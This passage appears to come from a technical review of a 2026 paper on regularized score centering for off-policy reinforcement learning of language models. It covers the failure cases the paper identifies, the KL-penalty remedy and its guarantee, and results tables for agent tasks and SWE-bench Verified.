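Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, looked for situations in which score centering fails. The first is the approximation with 128 tokens. They replaced it with an unbiased estimate, the average score of extra tokens that the engine draws at each position. Every version of this estimate gave a higher final score than the approximation. Marek and Ryabinin had found no loss from the approximation, but they used responses of at most 1,024 tokens. In their mathematics tests, Bai and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens and made one run per setting.

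The second difficulty is that an action's value depends on what the policy does next. In Crafter, a survival game, gathering a resource is worth little in data from a sampler that rarely uses it. Centering keeps that low value even if the learner has discovered what the resource is for. The third difficulty is that a long interval between refreshes gives the two policies more time to diverge. On arithmetic puzzles, score centering eventually fell far behind even with the unbiased estimate.

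Their remedy adds a KL penalty at every token:

$$(r-b)\,\Big(f(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) - \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(w)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\big]\Big) - \beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu).$$

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one a baseline introduces on stale data. It averages over the learner's distribution, so it mainly penalizes tokens that have become likely under the learner but that the sampler rarely produces. The weight $\beta$ sets its strength, and refreshing the sampler also changes the reference.

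Bai and colleagues prove that training with the penalty can bring a single response close to the expected quality of the best of $N$ responses from the starting model. The number of refreshes needed grows with $\log N$. Without the penalty, the number in their guarantee is also proportional to the maximum response length. The proof sets $\beta = 2$ and assumes that the learner fits each batch of data accurately. The agent experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, so the theorem supports using a penalty more than it supports this value of $\beta$.

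They trained a four-billion-parameter model on six interactive tasks, refreshing the sampler every 64 updates. The table gives final scores averaged over three runs. The second column combines importance weights with PPO's clipping rule, and the last two use capped weights.

| Task | Weights with PPO clipping | Score centering | Score centering with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 74.8 | 52.2 | 74.8 |
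| TextWorld Cooking | 99.7 | 92.1 | 99.9 |
| AppWorld | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI | 1.8 | 0.3 | 18.1 |
| Crafter | 9.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Craftax | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The penalty improved on centering in all six tasks. PPO's clipping, which also keeps the learner near a recent policy, beat centering without a penalty in five of them. Limiting the learner's movement therefore seems to matter more in these tasks than removing drift.

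Results on software engineering were less uniform. Bai and colleagues trained a model to repair real programs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, with one run per setting.

| Learning rate | Capped weights only | Centering | Centering, capped weights | Centering, penalty | Centering, capped weights, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 52.3% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 51.5% | 21.1% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 54.5% |

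At the lower rate, the penalty helped when there were no weights but hurt when there were. At the higher rate, where the learner moved further from its sampler, the penalty helped in both cases. But capped weights with neither centering nor a penalty scored 51.5% at that rate, well above both versions of centering without a penalty. None of the methods compared combines the penalty with uncentered scores, so the results don't show how much centering still contributes once a penalty limits the learner's movement.
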